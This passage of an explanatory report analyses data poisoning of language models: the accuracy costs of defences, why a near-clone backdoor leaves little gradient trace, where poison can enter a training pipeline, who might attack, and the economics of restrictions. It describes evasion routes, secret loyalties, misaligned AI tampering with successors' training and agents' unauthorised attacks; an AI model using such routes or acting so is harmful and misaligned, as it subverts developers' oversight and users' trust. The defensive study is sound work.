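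Private fine-tuning also lowers accuracy. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) gives results for Llama-3.2-1B on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Accuracy was 79.5% with ordinary fine-tuning and 46.2% with private fine-tuning at ε = 3. Guessing would give about 33%. Relaxing the privacy guarantee to ε = 8 raised accuracy by only two points. On sorting news articles by topic, an easier task, accuracy fell from 90.1% to 75.3%.

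In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) tested how private fine-tuning affects a model's ability to learn new facts. They fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, on Wikipedia articles written after its pretraining, including 124 about recent AI products and related subjects. They then asked the model to write those articles and measured the share of its claims that the originals supported. The share was 32.9% before fine-tuning and 37.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. After private fine-tuning, it was 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at the stricter ε = 8, where the model showed no measurable gain.

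A private model learns a fact only if the fact appears several times in its training data, and under stricter privacy settings it failed to learn even the most frequent facts that Ramesh and colleagues tested. It made false statements in place of the facts it hadn't learned, which is worse in a medical or legal assistant than leaving a gap.

Actual protection may be better than the theory guarantees. When Ma and colleagues attacked private learners, they did less damage than the bound allows, though the attacks worked once they could poison enough examples. Results for neural networks are less encouraging. *Witches' Brew* (2020) reports that reducing one attack's success rate to below 15% on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy by more than 20 points. *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (2023) describes an early study that found some protection against particular poisoning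 attacks but unpromising results for backdoors. Differential privacy may be worth the lost accuracy to a developer who needs privacy anyway, but it doesn't seem worth it solely as a defence against hundreds of poisoned documents.

### Why an effective backdoor can leave almost no trace

A gentler approach is to discourage the model from reacting sharply to small changes in its input. In *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, Diego Granziol analyses this defence using kernel regression, a simple method that also describes extremely wide neural networks under idealised conditions. It predicts the answer for an input x by adding up the influence of every training example:

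f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), where k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2ℓ²)).

The weights αᵢ come from fitting the training data. The kernel k measures similarity, and ℓ sets how far each example's influence reaches.

Suppose an attacker adds m nearly identical examples with the label 1. Let r be the distance between these examples and an input that carries the trigger. If the poison dominates the model's answer there, it changes that answer by

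Δf = exp(−r²/(2ℓ²)) × m/(nλ + m),

where n is the number of training examples and λ is the strength of an ordinary penalty that keeps the model simple. The attack gets stronger as m grows, but levels off once m is much larger than nλ.

A defender might notice the backdoor because the model's output changes unusually fast near the trigger. Granziol measures this trace by the square of the slope at the triggered input, and proves that

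trace = (r²/ℓ⁴) × (Δf)².

For a given r and ℓ, doubling the attack's strength therefore quadruples the trace. But the trace also depends on r, and can vanish while the attack remains strong. The values in the table are for ℓ = 1 and enough poison for the attack's strength to have levelled off.

| r/ℓ | Attack strength | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.368 |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.0099 |
| 0.01 | almost 1 | 0.0001 |

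When r/ℓ falls from 1 to 0.1, the attack becomes 64% stronger and the trace 37 times smaller. The poison in effect raises a hill in the model's output. A triggered input at the top of the hill gets the full effect, and the trace is small because the ground there is flat, unlike the steep sides. Granziol calls this the near-clone case, because the triggered input is almost a copy of the poisoned examples.

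Something like this happens in real networks. Granziol poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 and measured how far the network's internal representations of the nine other classes lay from the centre of the attacker's target class. The distances were 5.1 to 6.2 without the trigger and 1.1 to 1.8 with it. The network had learned to represent triggered pictures almost as if they belonged to the target class, although they looked nothing like it. Granziol didn't measure how much the remaining distance affects the theory.

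The proof of invisibility applies only to detectors that look for this trace. In the same measurements, the triggered pictures formed tighter groups than clean ones, a kind of difference that detectors such as SPECTRE are designed to detect.

### Paying for a smoother model

The defence adds a penalty to the training objective:

L + (κ/2) × ‖∇ₓL‖²,

where L is the usual penalty for wrong answers, ∇ₓL measures how quickly it changes with the input, and κ sets the strength of the defence. A larger κ makes the model less sensitive to small features such as triggers.

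Granziol proves that it also makes the kernel model worse at fitting its training data. The proof uses a quantity called the effective degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent patterns the model can fit. In a simplified case, a pattern of strength σ contributes

σ/(σ + λ + κg),

where g is how sharply the model must react to its input to use the pattern. With σ = 1 and λ = 0.1, the contribution is 0.91 without the defence and 0.48 when κg = 1. The formula is the same whether the pattern is a trigger or the shape of a cat's ear, so a useful pattern that requires the same sensitivity shrinks just as much.

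The table shows results for a deep network trained on CIFAR images, about 2% of which were poisoned. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| κ | Accuracy, 90 epochs | Attack success, 90 epochs | Accuracy, 450 epochs | Attack success, 450 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.9% | 82.1% | 84.2% | 88.2% |
| 30,000 | 79.2% | 72.0% | 82.3% | 82.0% |
| 100,000 | 75.2% | 6.6% | 79.1% | 70.7% |

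After 90 epochs, raising κ from 10,000 to 100,000 lowered accuracy by less than six points and nearly eliminated the backdoor. That is a smaller loss than the 20 points or more from voting or differential privacy on CIFAR-10, but the attacks were different and this defence has no guarantee.

Longer training also undid much of the protection in the most heavily defended network. It recovered almost four points of accuracy but raised the attack's success rate from 7% to 71%. Granziol concludes that longer training can improve the trade-off between accuracy and security, and some of the results in the table support this. With κ at 30,000 and 450 epochs, the network was 1.4 points more accurate than with κ at 10,000 and 90 epochs, and the attack worked equally well. But with κ at 100,000, longer training produced about the same accuracy and attack success as κ at 30,000 had after 90 epochs. The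 paper's claim to have produced the first networks "immune to data poisoning" is hard to reconcile with these figures.

One step in the theory also looks doubtful. Granziol argues that the penalty acts like an increase in ℓ, which should make the near-clone case harder to reach. But if r stays the same, a larger ℓ makes r/ℓ smaller, which brings the attack closer to that case.

### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

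*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* proves that one penalty reduces one kind of model's ability to fit its training data. The paper draws a much broader conclusion, that a loss of expressive power is "unavoidable" for any defence that eliminates poisoning, but the theorem doesn't apply to defences that leave the training objective alone. For example, a developer who knew which examples were poisoned could delete them and train as usual, with no loss of capacity. Finding those examples is a separate, difficult problem.

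A model that fits its training data less closely isn't necessarily less accurate. Developers often use penalties of this general kind to improve accuracy on new data, because they stop a model from learning chance patterns in the training set. In Granziol's experiments, a larger κ always lowered accuracy on test images, but this doesn't follow from the theorem.

Restricting what a model can fit doesn't necessarily make it more secure. In *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, Granziol and Flynn (2025) studied linear regression with an ordinary penalty on large weights, which is one such restriction. At realistic settings, with about 1% of the data poisoned, a stronger penalty tended to make the poison more effective. According to the later paper, the new defence amounts to strengthening this same penalty when the model is linear. A developer who used it in that setting might therefore make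 the model fit the data less well and also make the attack easier.

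## How can a developer map where poison could enter?

A guarantee against 250 poisoned documents is of little use to a developer who doesn't know whether an attacker could add 25 or 25,000. The number depends on the source, because the people who can write a web page are different from those who can answer questions as a contractor or replace a saved copy of the model. Security engineers call the points where an attacker could influence a system its attack surface. To map it, a developer works out who can write to each source, how much they could add, and which checks their material must pass before it affects the model's weights.

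### Text from outside

Anyone who can publish a web page can add text to a web crawl, and automated posting makes thousands of additions practical. Filters then discard most of them. Only about one in 25 of the comments that Graf and colleagues planted on archived pages survived. The attacker also can't choose which pages a developer will use, so Banerjee and Aarne call this approach "spray and pray".

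An attacker can improve the odds of poisoning a dataset by timing an edit well. Wikipedia releases periodic downloadable snapshots, and Hershkovitz describes how an attacker could edit an article just before the next one. Volunteers may correct the live article the same day, but the snapshot keeps the false version, and a developer may train on it months later.

Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and the pages can change after the list is published. For these datasets, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), recommends cryptographic hashes, which are short codes that change if anyone alters a file. If the publisher releases hashes with the list, a developer can reject every page that has changed since. Hashes don't help if a page already contained poison when the publisher saved it.

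Anyone with an account can publish code in a public repository, and that code may face weaker checks than web text. StarCoder2's filters kept about 94% of Poison Fountain's code. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a 2028 attack in which Chinese intelligence officers steal passwords from employees of an AI company, study its filters, and flood public repositories with code that those filters accept. The company's coding assistant then adds subtle security flaws whenever it recognises American software. This fictional scenario shows why a developer shouldn't assess outsiders and insiders separately, since outsiders can use inside knowledge to get poison past the filters.

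Licensed data come from publishers, online forums and data brokers. A stranger can't alter the data directly, but the supplier's staff can, and a forum's archive consists of strangers' posts. Hershkovitz warns that one compromised broker could pass the same bad data to many customers. A supplier can sign its files cryptographically to prove who sent them and that nobody has changed them since, but the signature doesn't reveal whether the data were poisoned before the supplier signed.

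### Answers, ratings and scoring programs

Post-training data come from fewer people, each of whom has more influence. Developers often hire outside companies to write example answers or judge which of two answers is better. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, lists this work as a point of attack in *ATLAS* (2026), its catalogue of attacks on AI systems, because somebody could alter the labels before the developer receives them.

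Hershkovitz cites a study of Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, in which 25–35% of responses looked suspicious or unreliable. He infers that a coordinated 3–5% of annotators could significantly alter a model. The study doesn't establish this, because careless answers tend to err in different ways and nobody measured their effect on a model.

A common check is to give each item to several people and accept the majority's answer. Suppose 4% of annotators are working together and three randomly chosen people judge each item. The chance that at least two of the three belong to the group is

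3 × 0.04² × 0.96 + 0.04³ ≈ 0.5%.

The group would therefore control about 470 judgements out of 100,000. It could control more if annotators can choose their own items. Hershkovitz notes that malicious workers can hide by labelling most items correctly. Example answers usually have a single author, so there may be no vote on them.

Anyone with an account can submit user feedback. Banerjee and Aarne describe attackers who provoke biased answers and then give them a thumbs-up, so that a developer who trains on the ratings gradually shifts the model towards that bias. How much poison an attacker can add this way depends on how many convincing accounts they can run. Conversations can also bring in outside text. If an assistant reads a malicious web page and the developer later trains on the conversation, a prompt injection on that page can end up poisoning the training data.

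Developers increasingly use models to write training data. Anyone who controls the model that writes the examples, or the instructions it receives, could influence all of them. Such control matters for attacks like Phantom Transfer, which needed thousands of poisoned examples and so would be difficult for most outsiders. Banerjee and Aarne worry that a compromised model could pass a secret loyalty to its successors this way, and research on subliminal learning suggests the text might look harmless.

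Reinforcement-learning environments are harder to assess by counting examples. An environment is a task, such as repairing software, and a program that scores each attempt. The model produces the attempts itself, so an attacker who alters a few lines of the scoring program can influence thousands of attempts without writing any. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, guidance from a non-profit foundation for software security, recommends protecting these scoring rules the same way as human feedback data. Different people should write, review and deploy them.

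### Downloaded models, filters and checkpoints

A developer may start from somebody else's model or use one to clean and rewrite data. MITRE's *Publish Poisoned Models* covers both new malicious models and altered copies of existing ones. Hershkovitz gives the example of an attacker who uploads a model as "GPT-J-unofficial" so that people mistake it for the genuine GPT-J. A developer who downloads a poisoned model also gets any backdoor in its weights, and further training may not remove it. Some model files also run code when a developer loads them, so a malicious file could give an attacker access to the rest of the pipeline.

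Engineers who maintain the data filters decide which training examples the model sees, even if they never add any. Banerjee and Aarne describe attackers who replace a filter with a less accurate one, or poison the data used to train the filter. An attacker could also make a filter delete honest documents, such as those that correct a false claim. A developer can test for tampering by sending known malicious samples through the filter, but this won't reveal a change that affects only the attacker's own poison.

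Poison can also enter through outside software. MITRE's catalogue refers to an incident in which an attacker compromised a component of a test version of PyTorch, a popular toolkit for training models, for about five days in December 2022. The attack targeted software rather than training data, but OWASP points out that such components often run where they can reach the data and the weights.

Finally, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. An administrator or intruder could replace one with a model trained elsewhere on as many poisoned examples as they like. Banerjee and Aarne are less concerned about crude damage, such as setting weights to zero or adding random noise, because it leaves obvious signs or makes the model suddenly worse than its earlier checkpoints. Hashes can show whether anyone has changed a finished model, but during training the weights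 change with every update, so there is no fixed version to compare them with.

### Who might attack, and why

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks into sabotage, which makes a model less capable or more expensive to run, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. They expect ordinary performance tests to reveal most sabotage. They consider sabotage unlikely now but more plausible if AI becomes central to weapons development, as nuclear technology was when the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian equipment.

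Subversion ranges from political bias through backdoors to secret loyalties. Bias is the easiest to detect because it appears whenever somebody asks about the subject. Developers may still struggle to remove it, and people disagree about what a neutral answer would be. In the most serious case, a secretly loyal model would plan on the attacker's behalf in many situations, without needing a trigger.

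Banerjee and Aarne think the difference between a backdoor and such a loyalty is mainly in the model's abilities. The same poison might give a weak model a simple bias but lead a more capable one to pursue a strategy. They are unsure whether poison from the web could ever create such a loyalty, since that might require more precise control over training. When they wrote, they thought models were not intelligent enough, or aware enough of their situation, to scheme for somebody else, but soon might be.

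*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper hosted by the machine-learning conference ICML, defines secret loyalty more broadly. A model has one if its outputs or actions advance a particular actor's interests and nobody has disclosed this to its operators, auditors or users. Lamerton and Roger's models, which favoured one politician in conversations with extremists, meet this definition even though they didn't plan anything.

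The paper also reports that a deployed frontier model systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This doesn't show that anybody poisoned the model or intended it to be loyal. The paper argues that a loyalty to a specific actor gives defenders something to search for. Searching would help most when there are few plausible beneficiaries, since Lamerton and Roger's auditors failed when they didn't know the politician's name.

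As for the attackers, Banerjee and Aarne consider four groups:

- **States** are the most likely, in their view, because they have the money, the skill and a record of sabotaging other technologies. The risk of discovery may restrain them.
- **Insiders** are moderately likely. They include recruited spies and employees with a grievance, but also executives, who can override security controls.
- **Misaligned AI systems**, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend, might tamper with the training of their successors.
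- **Terrorist groups** are moderately likely to try, but would probably be limited to crude poisoning of public data.

These are forecasts based on motives, resources and conduct in other fields. Banerjee and Aarne cite the DeepSeek R1 case as their example of an attack on a real model, but the evidence for poisoning there is weak. The observed cases are propaganda in web archives, a public campaign to spread bad code, and backdoors and narrow loyalties that researchers planted in their own test models.

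The four groups also leave out some likely attackers, such as hobbyists like Pliny and campaigners like those behind Poison Fountain. Banerjee and Aarne exclude ordinary criminals because ransomware and theft pay better for less effort. That may be right for chatbots, but an agent that can run code or move money would give criminals a much stronger motive.

### What published taxonomies can add

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack takes place, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Their lists of capabilities are useful for checking the "who can write" part of a map. The list for systems that make predictions has six entries, including control over training data, the model and source code. The list for generative systems has four and doesn't include source code. A developer training a language model should consult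 both lists, because filters and scoring programs are source code.

The categories for what an attacker knows are also useful, because an attacker who has read the filter's code can achieve more with the same number of documents. Vassilev and colleagues deliberately make no recommendation about how much risk to accept, since that depends on how people will use the system.

MITRE's catalogue rates each technique as "feasible", "demonstrated" or "realized", according to how far it has progressed from research to real incidents. It rates attacks through a data supplier as "realized" and poisoning a model as "demonstrated". The "realized" rating doesn't by itself show that anyone has successfully poisoned a deployed model through its supplier, because that entry also covers datasets containing ordinary malicious software. MITRE's *Poison Training Data* separates poison that arrives through suppliers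 from poison that an attacker adds after breaking in, and the two require different checks.

OWASP also ranks the main risks to applications built on language models. Its *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* put poisoning fourth, and the 2026 list puts it fifth, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. The drop doesn't mean poisoning has become rarer, because practitioners' judgement strongly influences the ranking, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) explains. Prompt injection came first, but would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone.

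A general list can help a developer remember to include contractors, but the developer needs its own records to find how many answers each contractor wrote and what share a second person checked.

### A map for an invented company

Suppose a company trains an assistant for programming and office work on 11 trillion tokens of text, then on several smaller datasets. The table maps the company's attack surface, with made-up figures and ratings. Ease of tracing depends on provenance, a record of where each piece of data came from and how it has changed. Priority is the order in which the company should improve its checks, with 1 the most urgent. The order depends on how likely an attack is, how much harm it would do and how much a better check would help.

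| Source | Who can write | What one attacker could add | Ease of tracing | Worst plausible effect | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web crawl (9 trillion tokens) | Anyone | Thousands of pages, before filtering | Poor: authors unknown | Simple backdoor | 8 |
| Public code (1.5 trillion tokens) | Anyone with an account | Thousands of files | Fair: accounts and edit histories | Insecure code after a trigger | 6 |
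| Licensed archives (500 billion tokens) | Suppliers' staff and contributors | Up to a whole delivery | Fair: supplier known, authors often unknown | False specialist knowledge | 9 |
| Contractors' answers (40,000) | 200 contractors | 200 answers | Good: each author recorded | Backdoor that survives until release | 1 |
| User ratings (2 million) | Any user | 20,000, from 1,000 accounts | Fair: accounts known, owners uncertain | Gradual bias | 10 |
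| Model-written answers (1 million) | Whoever controls the company's previous model | All of them | Fair: model known, cause hard to find | Secret loyalty | 5 |
| Reinforcement-learning environments (500) | Three suppliers and 20 engineers | A scoring program used in thousands of attempts | Good: version history | Harmful habit in an agent | 4 |
| Downloaded model that rewrites web text | Its makers, or an impostor | Changes to every page it rewrites | Poor: training data unknown | Backdoor or malicious software | 7 |
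| Data filters | Eight engineers | Nothing directly, but can admit or delete any document | Good: change log | Free passage for other poison | 3 |
| Checkpoints | Five administrators | A complete replacement model | Good: hashes | Any behaviour | 2 |

The checkpoints rank second, although only five people can access them, because a swapped checkpoint could do enormous damage and checking hashes takes little effort. User ratings rank last because poisoning them would probably produce a bias that the company can find with ordinary tests.

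The contractors' answers are a tiny dataset, but they rank well above the web crawl as an entry point for poison. Each contractor writes 200 answers, or 0.5% of the total. That is more than Souly and colleagues needed to plant a simple backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, so one dishonest contractor could be enough. An attacker using web comments would have to post thousands to get as many past the filters.

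The order of training also matters, because later clean training can weaken poison from the web, as it did in Graf and colleagues' experiment. The contractors' answers come nearer the end, so there may be less clean training left to weaken any poison in them. Banerjee and Aarne also think developers probably check post-training data less carefully because they underestimate the threat from insiders. They did not measure this, so a company should compare its own checks on both kinds of data before relying on their judgement.

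The web has far more potential attackers, which counts in the other direction. Suppose an attack through the web is certain, and each contractor has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being hostile. The chance that at least one of the 200 is hostile is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%.

Assuming the two attacks would do equal harm, the web is the greater danger only if an attempt there is more than about 18% as likely to succeed as one by a hostile contractor. A company that trained on the web crawl and did little post-training might reasonably reverse the ranking.

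Better checks are also much more practical for the smaller dataset. At three minutes per answer, one person could read all 40,000 in 2,000 hours, or about a working year. Reading the web crawl at 250 words a minute would take roughly 225,000 working years. A reader might miss poison that looks innocent, but the company could still remove a suspected contractor's work and lose only 0.5% of the answers.

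A single contractor probably couldn't plant a secret loyalty, because Lamerton and Roger used about 60,000 examples to create a narrow one, which is more than this entire dataset contains. The model that writes a million answers produces enough examples for one, so the company should worry about different effects from different sources.

### Unknown writers and insiders who know the map

A map can include only the sources a developer knows about. MITRE's *Publish Poisoned Datasets* describes attackers who release a new dataset or an altered copy of an existing one. If another group includes that copy in a larger collection, a developer who downloads the collection may never learn about the attacker. Even a complete list of web addresses wouldn't identify who wrote each page.

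Data inherited from other models make this harder. Web pages already contain model-written text, so a developer can inherit another model's biases without choosing to use that model. The downloaded model in the table has its own training data, which may include text from still earlier models. If one of these models turns out to be compromised, good records can help the developer find the affected data, but the developer can't use them to confirm that a model is clean.

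The map can also help an attacker, because an insider who knows the priorities can choose the source that gets the least attention. The company should therefore make unpredictable checks on its lowest-ranked sources too. Banerjee and Aarne suggest dividing knowledge of the filters between teams so that fewer people understand the whole system. They acknowledge that this slows work, could make the filters worse, and concentrates power in the few people who still know everything. An executive who can approve exceptions may be able to bypass the checks.

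Insiders may soon include AI agents. Hershkovitz warns that agents with continuous access to internal data could become a route for poisoning if an attacker gains control of them. If a company lets one agent collect data, edit filters and manage checkpoints, an attacker who controls that agent could use three parts of the map at once.

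## What capability and speed can a developer give up for security?

The surest way to keep strangers from poisoning a model is to train it only on text they can't write. Suppose the invented company with 11 trillion tokens of text drops its web crawl and public code. It keeps 500 billion tokens of licensed archives, less than 5% of the total, and has to remove forum posts from those too. At 20 tokens per weight, 500 billion tokens are enough to train a model with 25 billion weights, down from 550 billion weights. The company's own staff, contractors and suppliers could still poison the model.

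### The price of leaving out the web

Some of the best evidence on this loss of capability comes from research on copyright. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected text that is in the public domain or that its owners allow anyone to reuse. They trained identical models with 1.7 billion weights on 28 billion tokens from this and other datasets, then gave them seven multiple-choice tests. The table shows scores on two of the tests and the average across all seven, which would be about 29% for guessing.

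| Training data | MMLU (academic and professional subjects) | HellaSwag (everyday situations) | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL3M (almost all government documents) | 26.3% | 29.9% | 34.2% |
| Common Pile (freely reusable text) | 29.5% | 39.9% | 39.2% |
| OSCAR (lightly filtered web text) | 27.6% | 40.8% | 39.4% |
| FineWeb (carefully filtered web text) | 29.1% | 48.2% | 42.4% |

(The published averages are one to two points higher, apparently because they include an eighth test.)

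Giving up most of the web lowered scores by about three points compared with FineWeb and by almost nothing compared with OSCAR. The loss varied by benchmark, with no gap on MMLU and an eight-point gap on HellaSwag. Kandpal and colleagues note that HellaSwag scores depend on text such as personal blogs, hobby sites and tutorials, which the Common Pile mostly lacks. Those are also among the easiest places for an outsider to publish.

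KL3M is the closest of the four to a dataset of trusted sources, since outsiders can't easily add to government documents. It did much worse than the others, though this may be because government documents cover a narrow range of subjects and styles.

The team also trained a model with 7 billion weights on a trillion tokens. It averaged 54.7% on 11 tests, while five models of the same size, trained on the same amount of unlicensed text, averaged between 48.6% and 54.5%. It beat all five at writing code but scored lowest on HellaSwag. Other groups built those five models with their own methods, so this comparison is less reliable than the one in the table.

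A shortage of text is probably the bigger problem. After filtering, the Common Pile holds about 460 billion tokens, and the team reached a trillion by repeating many of the sources six times. Qwen3 8B, an Alibaba model of similar size trained on 36 trillion tokens, averaged 71.3% on the same tests. A developer would have to go through the Common Pile 78 times to train on that many tokens. Qwen3's lead of almost 17 points may come partly from better training methods, so it doesn't measure the value of the extra text alone.

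A developer worried about poison couldn't trust all of the Common Pile, because a licence doesn't show who might have tampered with a text. About 43% of the training mixture came from public code, wikis, chat logs and question-and-answer sites, where strangers can contribute. Without those sources, about 340 billion tokens would remain, nearly half of them from patents.

A developer with enough money could license newspapers, textbooks and journals that a freely reusable dataset has to leave out. It could also keep part of the web by vetting publishers. Kandpal and colleagues checked the licences of the 1,000 largest sites in their web data by hand, and a developer could similarly check who controls each site.

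### When stricter filtering costs little

Less drastic restrictions can sacrifice very little capability and require little extra computation. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep knowledge relevant to biological weapons out of models with 6.9 billion weights. Their stricter filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. The team saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. A gentler version used a small classifier to identify and keep harmless documents that the list had flagged. This took only about 0.8% as much computation as training the model.

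This suggests that a developer could lose one document in 12 to false alarms without a visible drop in general ability. That is more than TraceGuard's average of 5% of clean examples wrongly removed. But O'Brien and colleagues kept the number of training tokens the same by repeating a little of the remaining text. Their filter also removed mainly biology text, while most of their tests of general ability covered other subjects. If a poison filter's mistakes fell mostly on one specialist field, the model could become much worse in that field while its overall score barely changed.

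Stricter filtering can even improve a model. In Kandpal and colleagues' comparison, FineWeb beat the lightly filtered OSCAR by three points with the same number of tokens, probably in large part because it contains less junk. This doesn't necessarily make the model more secure, since Zhang and colleagues found that quality filters often pass poison about as readily as ordinary text.

Neither Kandpal and colleagues nor O'Brien and colleagues poisoned their training data, so their results show what developers give up by restricting training data, but not how much protection against poisoning they gain. Filtering by a list of terms works for dangerous biology because the subject has its own vocabulary, but it can miss poison, which may contain only ordinary words.

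### Waiting, ratings and records

A developer could also refuse to train on web pages less than a year old. In November 2025, this rule would have excluded almost all of the pro-Kremlin Pravda network's English-language pages in Common Crawl. But those pages would have become eligible for training a year later, so waiting helps only if somebody identifies the network in the meantime.

This leaves the model knowing less about recent events, though it can partly make up for that by reading new pages when somebody uses it. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models did well on biology questions when given a passage containing the answer. Reading new pages replaces some of the risk of poisoning with a risk of prompt injection.

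A company that didn't want to train on user feedback could pay vetted people to rate answers instead. Replacing 2 million ratings at one minute each would take about 17 person-years of work, which a large company could afford. But a small group of raters would be less representative of the model's users, and some raters might also be dishonest.

It is harder to estimate how much capability a developer would lose by limiting model-written text. Kandpal and colleagues left out datasets written by language models because their copyright status was unclear, and still trained a competitive model. But they compared it mainly with models from 2023 and 2024, so this doesn't show what a developer would lose today. A narrower rule would sacrifice less capability. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) suggests extra caution with data created partway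 through training, when an attacker might use the unfinished model to design poison for it. The developer would add such data only after checking where it came from.

Forethought also suggests that companies may need to keep details of their audits and filters from most staff, which would slow work and make mistakes harder to find. Kandpal and colleagues published their dataset and the code that produced it, so anyone, including attackers, can look for weaknesses in the filters.

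The storage needed for training records depends on what the developer saves. Banerjee and Aarne would like developers to save a snapshot at every training step, but expect storage to become a major bottleneck. Suppose a model has 550 billion weights, each taking up two bytes, and the developer updates them after every 10 million tokens. Training on 11 trillion tokens then takes 1.1 million updates, and saving the weights after each one would require about 1.2 million terabytes. Saving them after every thousandth update would require about 1,200 terabytes. The training text takes up only about 44 terabytes, so a developer can keep an exact copy of what the model saw in a tiny fraction of the space needed to save the weights after every update.

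The engineering may cost more than the disks. Forethought recommends finding out early whether defenders need a tamper-proof record of all training data, because companies would have to start building it well before the most serious attacks became possible. It also expects that AI could speed up this work. Banerjee and Aarne warn that many security measures impose "significant productivity taxes", but give no figures.

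### A break-even calculation

Even rough figures can show a developer which uncertainties matter most. In this example, all the numbers are invented. A company is considering a set of restrictions that would lower its model's benchmark score by two points and delay its release by six weeks. It values each point at $100 million and each week at $50 million, so the restrictions would cost $500 million. A harmful backdoor would do $50 billion of damage, and the restrictions would halve the chance of one. If p is the probability of a harmful backdoor without the restrictions, they are worth their cost when

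p × 0.5 × $50 billion > $500 million,

which means when p is above 2%. The table shows how this threshold moves when one of the other numbers changes.

| What changes | Range | Threshold for p |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the restrictions | $250 million to $1 billion | 1% to 4% |
| Reduction in the chance of a backdoor | 75% to 25% | 1.3% to 4% |
| Damage from a backdoor | $500 billion to $5 billion | 0.2% to 20% |

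The company can estimate the cost fairly well by training small models on restricted data and working out what sales it would lose during a delay. The damage is much less certain, and p is probably the least certain. One expert might put p at 0.01% and another at 10%. The first would reject the restrictions in every row of the table, while the second would accept them in almost all of them.

Past experience doesn't narrow this range much. If each release had a 2% chance of containing a harmful backdoor, a hundred releases would still have a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of containing none. The developers might also have missed a backdoor in a release that seemed clean.

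Cheap measures are easier to justify. If better records cost $5 million and reduced the chance of a harmful backdoor by 5%, they would be worth their cost if p were above 0.2%. A company that can't agree on p could start with these measures, even if it still disagreed about giving up web data.

### Who pays for the damage?

The calculation also depends on whose losses the company counts. If customers and the public would suffer $45 billion of the $50 billion in damage, the restrictions would be worthwhile for everyone as a group when p was above 2%, but a company that considered only its own losses would reject them unless p was above 20%.

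Competition makes this worse, because a company that delays a model may lose customers to one that doesn't. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, calls for tools to slow AI development and says each company faces "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, that Anthropic had delayed its first Claude model by about six months. Anthropic made that decision just before ChatGPT appeared, and Amodei believed it had "real commercial consequences".

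Customers might reward security, but they have trouble judging it. Banerjee and Aarne contrast poisoning with outages, which immediately cost a company revenue and annoy its customers. A backdoor may stay hidden for years, so a buyer can't easily tell a careful developer from a careless one. They conclude that market incentives alone probably won't lead companies to spend enough on protection. Companies still have some reason to invest, since a developer that found lasting effects from poisoned pretraining data might have to restart training.

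Governments could use their position as large buyers to strengthen these incentives. The potential value of the US Defense Department's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023. Banerjee and Aarne propose voluntary security standards that agencies could use when choosing a supplier. They also propose exercises in which experts try to compromise a developer's systems. Participation would be voluntary at first but could become compulsory in the third year for developers with large federal contracts.

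Amodei (2026) is more optimistic about competition. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* describes a "Race to the Top" in which companies copy one another's responsible practices to attract staff and sometimes customers. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible for public commitments but probably works less well for data security. Recruits can't easily compare how carefully two companies check their contractors' answers, and publishing the details would help attackers.

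### Anthropic's six-week delay

In the same essay, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was mainly meant to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. Earlier in the year, by contrast, Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks and OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks, both over concerns about AI agents that had carried out unauthorised attacks, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune*.

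Data poisoning isn't among the announced reasons. Better security around the weights could make it harder to replace a checkpoint, but it wouldn't remove a poisoned web page from the training data. The case is therefore mainly evidence of how much time a leading company will give up for security and alignment in general.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), the research group METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks now bring about as much progress as three months did a year earlier.

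In addition to the delay, Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to alignment, security and related projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). But smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei expects it to make up some, but far from all, of the lost time.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the delay will postpone dangerous AI capabilities by much less than six weeks. Its median estimate is two to three days, which it considers a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland, who wants AI development to slow down much more, sees this as a weakness of the policy. A developer who wants time for security work could find so small a loss of progress acceptable. However, the estimate comes from a model of long-term AI progress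 and doesn't measure the sales Anthropic might lose by releasing its next product later.

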